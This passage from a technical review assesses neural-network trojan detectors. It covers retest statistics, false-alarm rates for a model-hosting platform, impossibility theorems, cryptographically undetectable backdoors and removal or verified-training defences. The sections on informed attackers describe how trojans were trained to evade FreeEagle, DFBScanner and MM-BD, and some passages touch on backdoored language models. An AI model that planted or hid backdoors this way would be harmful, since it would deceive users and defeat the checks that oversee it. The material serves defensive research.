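The broadest comparison comes from Yu, Fang and colleagues, who built DFBScanner. They ran older detectors on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean networks, with 12 architectures and ten kinds of attack. They also re-tuned the older detectors' thresholds for each combination of architecture and dataset, which should have helped them. (DQ is the test that looks for one unusually high average weight in the final layer.)

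| Detector | Result in its own paper | TPR in the retest | FPR in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | AUROC 0.99 | 22.42% | 10.48% |
| FreeEagle | TPR 65%, FPR 4%, all models pooled | 37.92% | 12.38% |
| MM-BD | TPR mostly 73% to 100%, FPR 0% to 13% | 38.67% | 21.43% |
| BARBIE | TPR at least 84%, FPR 0.3% to 3.7% on the main datasets | 87.85% | 59.05% |
| DQ | TPR 80% to 96%, FPR 2% to 4% | 64.08% | 11.43% |
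| Neural Cleanse, with the training set | 6 of 6 trojaned networks, no false alarms | 45.33% | 13.81% |

BARBIE has a high TPR, but it also flags 59% of clean networks. Flagging 59% of all networks at random would catch 59% of the trojaned ones, so BARBIE's advantage over guessing is about 29 percentage points. FreeEagle's advantage is about 26 points and MM-BD's is about 17. DQ, the simplest of them, has an advantage of 53 points, although it fails completely on some architectures.

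Two of these rows need a correction. The total for Neural Cleanse is probably a misprint, because its results on the four datasets average about 58%. BARBIE's percentages fit a slightly larger set of 1,350 trojaned and 232 clean networks, which Yu, Yin and colleagues used to test HTell. They report the same figures for BARBIE there.

The people who ran these tests had a rival detector to promote. The HTell tests aren't independent confirmation, since six of the seven HTell researchers also worked on DFBScanner. Some of the team's own results are also hard to reconcile. Both benchmarks have 280 trojaned and 44 clean networks for Tiny-ImageNet, and DF-TND's FPR was 2.3% on both, yet its TPR was 26.79% on one and 0.7% on the other. Random sampling is very unlikely to explain that gap. It would be unwise to rely on the exact figure in any one row, but the general drop is too large and too consistent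 to dismiss.

### Where the gap comes from

FreeEagle is the most informative case, because another rival team got very different results with it. Zhang and colleagues, who built BARBIE, tested FreeEagle on the same four architectures as Fu and colleagues and on nearly the same datasets. They largely reproduced the original results. For class-agnostic patches, FreeEagle's TPR was between 90% and 100%, where Fu and colleagues had found 97% to 99%. For class-specific patches, blends and filters it was between 66% and 77%, against 70% to 89% originally. (Both teams are at Zhejiang University, which may have made it easier to repeat the original set-up.)

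New triggers then lowered the rate. When the trigger differed from picture to picture, FreeEagle detected 33% of the trojaned VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and 18% of those for handwritten digits. It still detected 98% of the GoogLeNets trained on traffic signs, but in the DFBScanner benchmark it found only 46% of the trojans in traffic-sign networks, across six architectures. The low rates therefore probably depend on the architecture or the training as well as on unfamiliar triggers.

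The training differed too. Fu and colleagues trained their networks for 20 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.025, and for class-agnostic trojans, poisoned pictures made up 20% of the data. Yu, Fang and colleagues used 50 or 100 passes, a learning rate of 0.001 and 10% poisoned pictures. Any of these changes could alter how strongly the trojan marks the later layers. Nobody has varied them one at a time for FreeEagle in these tests, so their separate effects are unknown.

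MM-BD's poor results are partly due to the patches used, and not only to unfamiliar architectures. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where it detected every patch trojan with nine source classes. Yu, Yin and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset with eight patches of other sizes, colours and positions, and it detected 25% of the trojans. Among their CIFAR-10 networks other than GoogLeNets, MM-BD caught every network trojaned with one particular patch but only four of the 20 trojaned with another. On GoogLeNets it did worse than guessing, flagging 6% of the trojaned networks and half of the clean ones.

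Yu, Yin and colleagues found that BARBIE had a false positive rate of 5%, or one network in 20, for VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, close to the 3.65% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. For GoogLeNets on traffic signs, they found a rate of 75%, compared with 0.29% in the original report. They suggest that BARBIE could not handle the variation among their clean networks, which they had trained from scratch with different random seeds.

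The retest may also have given BARBIE too few clean networks to set its normal ranges. Zhang and colleagues had about 60 per dataset. Yu, Yin and colleagues had 150 for calibrating older detectors, across 20 combinations of architecture and dataset. That is seven or eight per combination if they were spread evenly. With eight reference networks, a new clean network has a 2 in 9 chance of falling outside the range on any given indicator, compared with 2 in 61 with 60. A model with 43 classes has 1,942 indicators, and the margin that BARBIE adds to each range may be far too small when only eight networks define it. If so, the FPR of 59% is partly due to the shortage of clean networks.

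Two teams can get opposite results from the same detector, and the reasons are hard to trace. On GoogLeNets with class-agnostic patches on traffic signs, Fu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected 100% of the trojans and ABS 56%. For the same architecture, dataset and type of trigger, Zhang and colleagues found 0% for Neural Cleanse and 99% for ABS. The patches may have differed, and Neural Cleanse is known to miss large ones, but small choices in the code could matter just as much. Because Neural Cleanse can easily be made to fail, a new detector that beats it isn't necessarily good.

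### Tests by outsiders

The Rayan AI Contest, described by Nafisi and colleagues, comes closest to a neutral test. The organisers kept the test networks private and allowed one minute of computation per model on a single GPU. The winning team classified 79% of the models correctly, Nafisi and colleagues came second with 78%, and the tenth team managed 65%. These results can't be compared directly with the TPRs and FPRs above, because accuracy combines missed trojans and false alarms in one number. The time limit would have ruled out FreeEagle on most networks, since Fu and colleagues needed between 18 seconds and 18 minutes per model to run it.

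People who design attacks also test detectors, but they have an incentive to show that detectors fail. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, ran BARBIE's official code on 200 clean and 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 networks and found a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 7.3%. The low TPR applies to one new kind of trojan, which they had good reason to make hard to detect. Their FPR is more useful because they had less at stake in it. It is twice what Zhang and colleagues reported but far below the 62% that Yu, Yin and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), FreeEagle flagged a network with a strong trojan but missed one whose trigger worked less often.

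The US research programme TrojAI had detectors from many teams to compare. Reese and colleagues identified clean networks that detectors had trouble recognising as clean, and treated them as possible cases of natural vulnerabilities. On average, these networks had gone through stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples, so a developer who takes extra care over security may be more likely to cause a false alarm. The dataset also mattered. Reese and colleagues suggest that some datasets produce networks with trigger-like weaknesses, or that the detectors generalise badly to networks trained on those datasets.

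The team that built both HTell and DFBScanner obtained their high scores on networks it had trained itself. Other teams might get similar results, but FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE also scored well when only their own designers had tested them.

### The networks behind a threshold

FreeEagle, HTell and DFBScanner need no images to test a suspect model, but all three rely on calibration networks that were trained on images. Yu, Fang and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks to calibrate DFBScanner, while HTell used 85 clean and 485 trojaned networks. For all three detectors, the calibration networks were trained on the same datasets as the networks under test.

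A platform without a model's data would have to calibrate a detector on public images and hope that the threshold still works for that model. The main tests of these detectors don't show whether it would, because they never calibrate on one task and test on another.

*TRIGS* (2023) trains a classifier on clean and trojaned reference networks to recognise signs of a trojan. The classifier did about as well with 250 reference networks as with 1,000, provided that those networks had been trained on at least 8% of Tiny-ImageNet, or about 8,000 labelled images. Its AUROC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9 when the suspect networks had a different architecture from the reference networks.

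DFBScanner's calibration sets also included every kind of attack used in the main test, because Yu, Fang and colleagues trained two trojaned calibration networks for each combination of attack, architecture and dataset. To check how much this mattered, they calibrated on a random half of the attacks, and the TPR on CIFAR-10 dropped only from 90% to 88%. The FPR was less stable, ranging from 2.4% to 7.1% across four calibration sets, or from three to nine false alarms on the same 126 clean CIFAR-10 networks.

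That instability is expected with such small numbers. If a threshold wrongly flags 3 of 60 clean calibration networks, the measured FPR is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Very low rates are much harder to establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean networks, the usual 95% upper limit on its FPR is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean networks. The largest clean set in any of the tests above has a few hundred.

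MM-BD needs no calibration networks, although Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that clean classifiers for the same task would make detection easier because the defender could use them to set a threshold. In the DFBScanner retest, MM-BD's FPR was 21% instead of the intended 5%, even though Yu, Fang and colleagues tuned the threshold for each architecture and dataset to maximize performance.

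### Thresholds away from home

A threshold can fail on models that differ only in how they were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning has changed a language model's weights. It had a low false positive rate when every clean model came from the same training recipe. But it flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, a single change that any developer might make for ordinary reasons. They scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

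The remedy was to rescale each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models. This removed both false alarms, leaving none among six clean models, and the detector still found every trojaned model in that experiment. But the typical size has to be measured on clean fine-tuned models, so the remedy requires more calibration. The safety margin also shrank on other families of language model. For the weakest trojan, it was 2.2 times on the model used for development but only 1.34 times on a Qwen model, where the threshold was set from a single clean model.

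Published comparisons tend to hide this problem because researchers re-tune thresholds before comparing detectors. Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed thresholds in earlier papers gave "extremely poor performance" on their networks, and chose new ones using 30% of the networks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) sets each detector's threshold to maximise its accuracy on the test models themselves, though an appendix also reports results with thresholds based only on clean models. Re-tuning is a fair way to compare how good the methods' signals are, but a platform can't do it because it doesn't know which of its models are trojaned.

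Yu, Yin and colleagues say that calibrating HTell for a new architecture can be difficult. They also say that both fixed and calibrated thresholds tend to lose accuracy in open settings, where architectures and datasets come in many combinations, as they do on model platforms.

### Calibrating on the batch itself

Yu, Fang and colleagues also tested DFBScanner without a calibrated threshold or an average from known clean models. They imagined someone who downloads a collection of models and suspects that a few are trojaned. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they mixed one, two or three trojaned networks with 11 to 25 clean ones. DFBScanner then measured how similar each network's class scores were to the others' and flagged the outliers.

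| Trojaned networks per combination | Trojaned networks found | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 382 |
| 2 | 35 of 36 | 1 of 382 |
| 3 | 51 of 54 | 0 of 382 |

These results are excellent, and the detector needed no labels showing which networks were clean, but they depend on the batch. The networks must still share the same classes in the same order, and most must be clean because the majority defines what is normal. These networks also came from the same team and used the same training settings, so a trojan was probably the most conspicuous difference between them. In a batch from many unrelated sources, the outlier might instead be a clean network trained at a much lower learning rate.

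A platform may be able to assemble such batches for popular public tasks like CIFAR-10, but not for a rare-disease classifier, which is likely to be the only model of its kind on the site.

Yu, Yin and colleagues similarly used HTell's scores to rank the models in a contaminated collection. They measured average precision, which is 100% when every trojaned model ranks above every clean one. With 10 trojaned and 100 clean CIFAR-10 networks, it was between 91% and 100%, depending on the architecture. A reviewer can use a ranking to decide which models to examine first, but not to decide when to stop.

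### What the error rates mean for a platform

Suppose, purely for illustration, that HTell could scan all of the roughly 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face, with the error rates that its designers report, and that 100 of them contained trojans. If π is the share of models that are trojaned, the share of flags that are correct is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With a TPR of 99.03% and an FPR of 2.11%, HTell would find 99 of the 100 trojans and raise about 69,000 false alarms, so only about 0.14% of its flags would be correct. The number of false alarms is very uncertain because the FPR is based on nine mistakes among 426 clean networks. That result is also compatible with a true FPR of 1% or 4%, which would mean about 33,000 or 131,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be around 0.003%, or one false alarm per 33,000 clean models.

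Speed is less of a problem, at least for HTell. At 12.69 milliseconds per model, it would scan 3.27 million models in 11.5 hours, not counting the time to fetch and load the files. FreeEagle averaged 537.5 seconds per network in the HTell benchmark, so the same scan would take about 56 years on one GPU.

The calculation is hypothetical because these detectors work only on image classifiers. If those make up about 1.1% of the site, as they do among its more popular models, there are perhaps 36,000. HTell would wrongly flag about 760 of these, which a small team could work through in a few months. The daily workload is easier still. At the earlier estimate of 34 new image classifiers a day, the error rates and times from the HTell benchmark give:

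| Detector | FPR | False alarms per day | GPU time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 2.11% | 0.7 | Less than a second |
| FreeEagle | 12.5% | 4 | 5 hours |
| MM-BD | 19.4% | 7 | 4 hours |
| BARBIE | 59.05% | 20 | 58 hours |

So a platform could feasibly check every new image classifier with HTell and would get about five false alarms a week, if HTell does as well on other people's models as on its designers' own. If its FPR were 20%, the platform would get nearly 50 false alarms a week, and reviewers who find nothing wrong 50 times in a row will probably stop looking closely.

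Whether the false alarms are worth it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) points out that AUROC and accuracy don't capture this. In the scenario with 3.27 million models, the platform would get about 700 false alarms for each trojan it found. That might be acceptable if a flag only led to another automatic test, but not if it led to the model being taken down. For someone who has downloaded one classifier, a false alarm may do very little harm. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a user whose classifier is flagged could choose another, if one is available.

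### After a flag

Since most flags will be wrong, a platform needs a second check before it acts on one. The obvious choice is another data-free detector. If that detector had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and its errors were independent of HTell's, it would cut the 69,000 false alarms to about 3,450 and still flag 89 of the 99 trojans. About 2.5% of the remaining flags would then be correct.

However, the two detectors' mistakes are probably related. The clean networks that gave TrojAI's detectors trouble suggest that some clean models have properties that make them look trojaned. If a third of HTell's false alarms came from networks that also fooled the second detector, more than 25,000 false alarms would remain, and the second check would help much less than if the mistakes were unrelated. HTell and DFBScanner would be a particularly poor pair, because both look for the trojan's effect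 at the very end of the network.

A check that uses pictures would provide more independent evidence. The platform could find pictures for 760 flagged models much more easily than for 36,000, and most of the popular image classifiers come with the name of their training dataset. The platform could then run a slow detector such as Neural Cleanse on the flagged models alone. Neural Cleanse takes ten hours on a traffic-sign network, and at that rate one GPU could keep up with HTell's daily flags. Clean pictures would also let the platform apply Yang and colleagues' correction for natural features, which can be added to many existing detectors.

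A clean result from the second check shouldn't be enough to clear a model, though, because Neural Cleanse missed about 42% of the trojans in the DFBScanner benchmark even though it had the training data. If the platform cleared every model that passed the second check, it could clear about 41 of the 99 trojaned models that HTell had found. It would be safer to use the second check to decide which models a person examines first. The most convincing evidence of a trojan would be a recovered trigger that changes the model's predictions on ordinary pictures, which anyone can verify by running the model. A natural feature such as antlers can have a similar effect in a clean network, though.

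If someone fine-tuned a well-known public model, the platform may be able to compare the result with the original. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* describes such a method. It needs a clean checkpoint from before the fine-tuning, so it can't be used on models trained from scratch.

An honest uploader also needs a way to contest a flag. HTell outputs only a class and a number slightly above a threshold, which gives the uploader little to respond to. They could show that the suspicious class had many more training pictures than the others, or that they used an unusual learning rate. Either would be an innocent explanation for the score, but a trojaned model can have unbalanced training data too. They could also hand over the training data, if it isn't confidential, so that the platform could search it for poisoned pictures or retrain the model and compare the scores.

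An uploader's assurance that they did nothing wrong doesn't help their appeal. Somebody who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sincerely say the same thing, and their model would be just as dangerous to whoever downloaded it. An appeals process therefore has to judge the model separately from the person. A platform might reasonably label a model "under review" and leave the account alone, since a detector's evidence is almost never strong enough to support an accusation.

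## Attackers who know the detector, and proofs that some trojans escape

In most tests of these detectors, the attacker did not try to evade them. But someone who uploads a model to a platform controls its data, its training and every weight, and can use that control to try to evade detection. The code for DFBScanner and MM-BD is also public, so the attacker can repeatedly scan and modify a trojaned model, then upload only a version that passes.

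An attacker who can run the detector can keep training trojaned networks until one passes, without changing the attack. If the detector catches 97% of some kind of trojaned network and misses the rest at random, this takes about 33 attempts on average. A platform could keep its thresholds secret, but the attacker could still aim for a score well inside the normal range for clean networks. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also train the model to evade it.

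### What the detectors' designers found

The designers of three data-free detectors played this attacker themselves:

| Detector and networks | Ordinary TPR | TPR, informed attacker | Effect on the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle, traffic signs | 99% | 44% | Works only about 5% of the time |
| FreeEagle, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 43% | Also works much less often |
| DFBScanner, traffic signs | 98% | 2.5% | Success rate falls by 7.9 points |
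| DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 11.7% | Success rate falls by 9.4 points |
| MM-BD, CIFAR-10 | 91% | Missed the one network reported | Works 96% of the time |

The FreeEagle figures are the worst case from two attempts to evade it. In the milder attempt, Fu and colleagues trained networks to give less extreme posteriors, and the TPR fell only from 99% to 93% on traffic signs and from 88% to 82% on CIFAR-10. In the other, they confined the trojan to the feature extractor, which FreeEagle does not examine. The TPR on traffic signs was then 44%, but the trojan hardly worked any more. Its success rate was 5%, not far above the 2.3% expected from random guessing among 43 classes. The early layers apparently cannot turn a stop sign with a trigger into something that later layers treat as a speed-limit sign. When the attacker used more layers, the trojan worked better but also became easier to find.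 On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle's TPR rose from 43% to 67% when the attacker could use three layers past the feature extractor, and to 76% with six.

Fu and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot make a trojan both usable and evasive, but they tested this only with class-agnostic trojans. A class-specific trojan has to redirect only one class of input, such as stop signs, so it might be easier to fit into the early layers.

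DFBScanner fared much worse. Yu, Fang and colleagues took the final layer of a clean network, kept it fixed, and let the trojan develop in the earlier layers. DFBScanner reads only the final layer, so it must give the same result for the trojaned network as for the clean one. Its few detections were therefore in effect false alarms. Fixing the layer lowered the trojan's success rate by 8 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. An attacker can easily accept this, since a trojan that worked 99% of the time would still work about 90% of the time. A gentler version, which only discouraged the target's weights from standing out, lowered the success rate by less than three points, but DFBScanner then caught 65% of the trojans on CIFAR-10 and 57% on traffic signs.

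Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a network to keep the target class's maximum margin in line with the others. MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34, far above the 0.05 cut-off for detection. They stress that this training is slow, since one pass through the data took 642 minutes, while all 60 passes of ordinary training took 35. The extra computation also grows with the number of classes. But an attacker only has to do it once per model, and 11 hours of computing would do little to deter someone who wants a trojan in a widely used classifier.

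Each of the three teams attacked its own detector, so it had little reason to keep looking for a stronger attack once it had a result to report, and a determined attacker could probably find one.

### Why one part of the network is not enough

An attacker who controls training can influence which layers a trojan acts in. If a detector reads only the final layer, the attacker can keep the trojan out of that layer. Yu, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows DFBScanner can easily evade it this way, and they suggest inspecting earlier layers too. FreeEagle's results support this suggestion, because attackers had to give up far more to evade a detector that starts near the middle of the network.

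HTell also tests only the end of the network, yet it found almost every trojan in a feature extractor. But those attackers were not trying to evade HTell, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who was.

The informed attacker defeated MM-BD by controlling the one quantity it measures, even though MM-BD searches all the way from the pixels to the logits. A platform could run several detectors that measure different things, so that an attacker would have to evade them all at once. Doing so might weaken the trojan, as evading FreeEagle did, but none of these three teams tested an attacker against a combination of detectors.

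### Detection as a hypothesis test

A better detector might catch these informed attackers, but no detector can catch every possible trojan in every kind of data. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* by treating detection as a statistical test between two explanations of the same evidence.

Suppose a training set contains N examples, each consisting of a picture and its label. Clean examples follow a probability distribution P₀. If there is a trojan, a share γ of the examples comes from a second distribution, P_b, so the training set as a whole follows

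P₁ = (1 − γ)P₀ + γP_b.

The training set is clean or trojaned with equal probability, and a standard training algorithm trains a network on it. The detector must then classify the training set as clean or trojaned. Its risk is the probability that it is wrong, so guessing without evidence gives a risk of ½. A universal detector with error α must have a risk of at most α for every allowed pair of distributions.

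The rules must exclude some pairs, because there would be nothing to detect if P_b were the same as P₀. Pichler and colleagues require the total variation distance between the two to be at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. Their calculations use β = 0.001, so the clean and trojaned examples hardly overlap, which ought to make detection easy.

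They then define four types of detector, each with more information than the last:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained network and M clean examples |
| 1 | The whole training set and M clean examples |
| 2 | The whole training set and the exact clean distribution |
| 3 | The whole training set and the exact clean and trojan distributions |

A detector that has the training set can train the network itself, and one that knows the clean distribution can generate unlimited clean examples. Each type can therefore do at least as well as the types above it in the table, so a proof that Type 2 must fail also applies to Types 0 and 1. A data-free detector is a Type 0 detector with M = 0.

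Type 3 is an old problem with a known best solution. If half of the training examples are trojaned and β is 0.001, a single example is enough to reduce the risk to about 25%. Detection is hard because the defender doesn't know what the trojan looks like.

### The bound, and why it holds

Let |X| be the number of different training examples that could possibly occur, which Pichler and colleagues call the size of the alphabet. Their Theorem 1 states that a Type 2 detector can have error α only if

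N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α))).

For a large alphabet this is close to √(β|X| log(1/(2α))), so the training set has to grow with the square root of the alphabet's size. If the alphabet is infinite, no finite training set is large enough for any α below ½.

The proof resembles the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two of them are likely to share a birthday. Suppose there are 10¹² possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws all the trojaned examples from this list. The list contains only a thousandth of the possible examples, so the clean and trojaned distributions are almost as far apart as they can be.

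A detector can notice the list only if examples repeat, because without repeats, examples from a random list look exactly like examples from the whole alphabet. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the chance that any entry on the list appears twice is at most about 1 in 2,000. Averaged over all the lists the attacker might have picked, any detector is therefore wrong at least 49.95% of the time, so for each detector, at least one list causes that much error. With a bigger alphabet and a longer list, the attacker can bring the error as close to 50% as they like.

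According to the theorem, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and trojan on which it does no better than guessing. A different detector might catch that trojan easily, so the theorem does not imply that one trojan escapes all detectors.

With β at 0.001 and an allowed error of 10%, the bound gives these minimum training sets:

| Dataset | Training examples needed |
|---|---|
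| CIFAR-10 | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| Handwritten digits | 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult, a table of personal records | About 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease, a table of patient records | About 10⁵ |
| Iris, a small table of flower measurements | About 60 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Only the smallest tables come anywhere near the required size.

The bound does not depend on M, the number of clean examples. The proof assumes the detector knows the exact clean distribution, which is more informative than any number of clean samples, and the detector still fails. Adding clean validation data therefore would not make a data-free detector universal. The same limit applies to Neural Cleanse with a full training set and to MM-BD with no clean data.

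### What the theorem leaves open

The trojan in the proof is very different from a real one. The proof's clean pictures are equally likely to be any arrangement of pixels, so nearly all of them would be static. The definition also doesn't require the trojan to work. The attacker's list has no pattern, so a network trained on 1,000 of a billion entries could memorise those but not learn the others. A real attacker needs a rule that the network can learn, such as "a yellow square means speed limit", and such a rule may leave a trace that a detector can find.

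Pichler and colleagues also give a small example of a trojan that does work. Their data are points on a plane in two classes, and the detector checks whether the points look normal along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction moves the poisoned points so that their positions along it look the same as before. With half of 150 training points poisoned, the classifier's decisions change substantially, but the detector's p-value is 0.24, so it reports nothing. A detector that checked another direction could have noticed the change. Much the same thing happened to DFBScanner.

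Detection is possible when the alphabet is small enough. Theorem 2 guarantees a Type 2 detector with error α whenever

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

The detector compares how often each example occurs with how often it should. If there are only ten possible examples, a tenth of the training set is trojaned and N is 50,000, the error can be as low as about 0.1%. There are far too many possible images for this to work on image classifiers, so detecting trojans in them requires restricting the kinds of data or trojan.

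Clean samples can be valuable once there are such restrictions. Theorem 3 applies when a program can learn, from enough clean samples, to recognise data from a different source almost as well as possible. A detector with the training set and enough clean samples can then match the performance of the Type 3 detector, which is given the trojan's exact distribution, as closely as desired. The result does not extend to a platform that has the clean samples and the trained network but not the training set, because training may have destroyed some of the evidence.

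Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors must rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data, and that designers should expect attackers to know them. The data-free detectors already rely on a trojan leaving a particular trace, such as an unusually large margin, and the informed attackers succeeded by removing that trace.

### Trojans that cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a trojan that no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights and training data, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. The proof covers only models that use random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related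 result for deep networks that meet certain constraints, including a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, but neither proof covers a standard ResNet or VGG-16.

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. If those examples taught the network to recognise the trigger, the defender can repeat the training to get a second network that recognises it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better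 than chance when it was hard.

This result is little help to a platform because the platform has no examples of the trigger, and the result is about reconstructing the trigger's rule rather than detecting a trojan. The marketplace attacker also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training, and the known cryptographic trojans are planted through these.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

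A defender may be able to remove a trojan without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face with n hours, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each answer has about an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. A majority vote over many choices of u is then almost always correct, even though nobody knows which inputs cause the errors.

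A trojaned model is right about most inputs and wrong about a few that the attacker chose. If the true answers are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can estimate the answer for an input by querying the model at two random points on a line through it and extrapolating. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of occasional wrong answers. The attacker can't defeat this method by corrupting the area around one input, because the random points are usually far away. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs require the true answers to have a simple form, and they hold for any model that is accurate enough on average, including one with an undetectable trojan.

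These proofs do not yet cover image classifiers, because whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not close to a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that this kind of removal is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Some of their methods need clean labelled samples, and whichever method is used, the defender needs samples to check the model's accuracy. A platform with a private medical classifier has no such samples and knows little about the distribution.

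Practical methods for removing trojans usually need a few clean images too. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested their method, which limits how strongly each neuron can respond, on networks trained to evade MM-BD. It cut the trojans' average success rate to 2.3% and left the networks about 86% accurate. They do not report testing it on the network that evaded MM-BD with a p-value of 0.34. Since the platform does not know which models evaded detection, it would have to treat every model and accept some loss of accuracy in the clean ones.

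Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider two simpler remedies. The user could train the model a little further, but some trojans can survive this. The user could also add random noise to every input to mask the trigger. This works only if the user knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a stronger trigger.

### Checking how the model was made

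Another approach, verified training, checks the training instead of the finished network. The trainer supplies a mathematical proof that running a particular algorithm on particular data produced the weights. A customer can check the proof with much less work than repeating the training.

The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which normally starts from random weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a trojan by tampering only with this randomness, and the record of the data and code would then show no tampering. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were properly random, or several independent servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

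Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Such a proof suits a customer who has chosen the data and the algorithm and is buying only computing time. A customer who is also paying for expertise has no agreed procedure to check the training against. The proof suits a platform even less, because most uploaders finished training before the platform could influence how it was done.

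A simpler record might state only who trained the model. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their hidden pattern could serve this purpose, since only the original trainer can demonstrate knowledge of it. That would help if someone altered a trusted developer's model and posted it as an improved version, but it would not show that the developer was honest. Even a complete and valid proof that the training algorithm ran as promised does not rule out a trojan, because an honest trainer may have unknowingly used poisoned pictures. The record must therefore also show where the training data came from, and someone has to check those data for poison.
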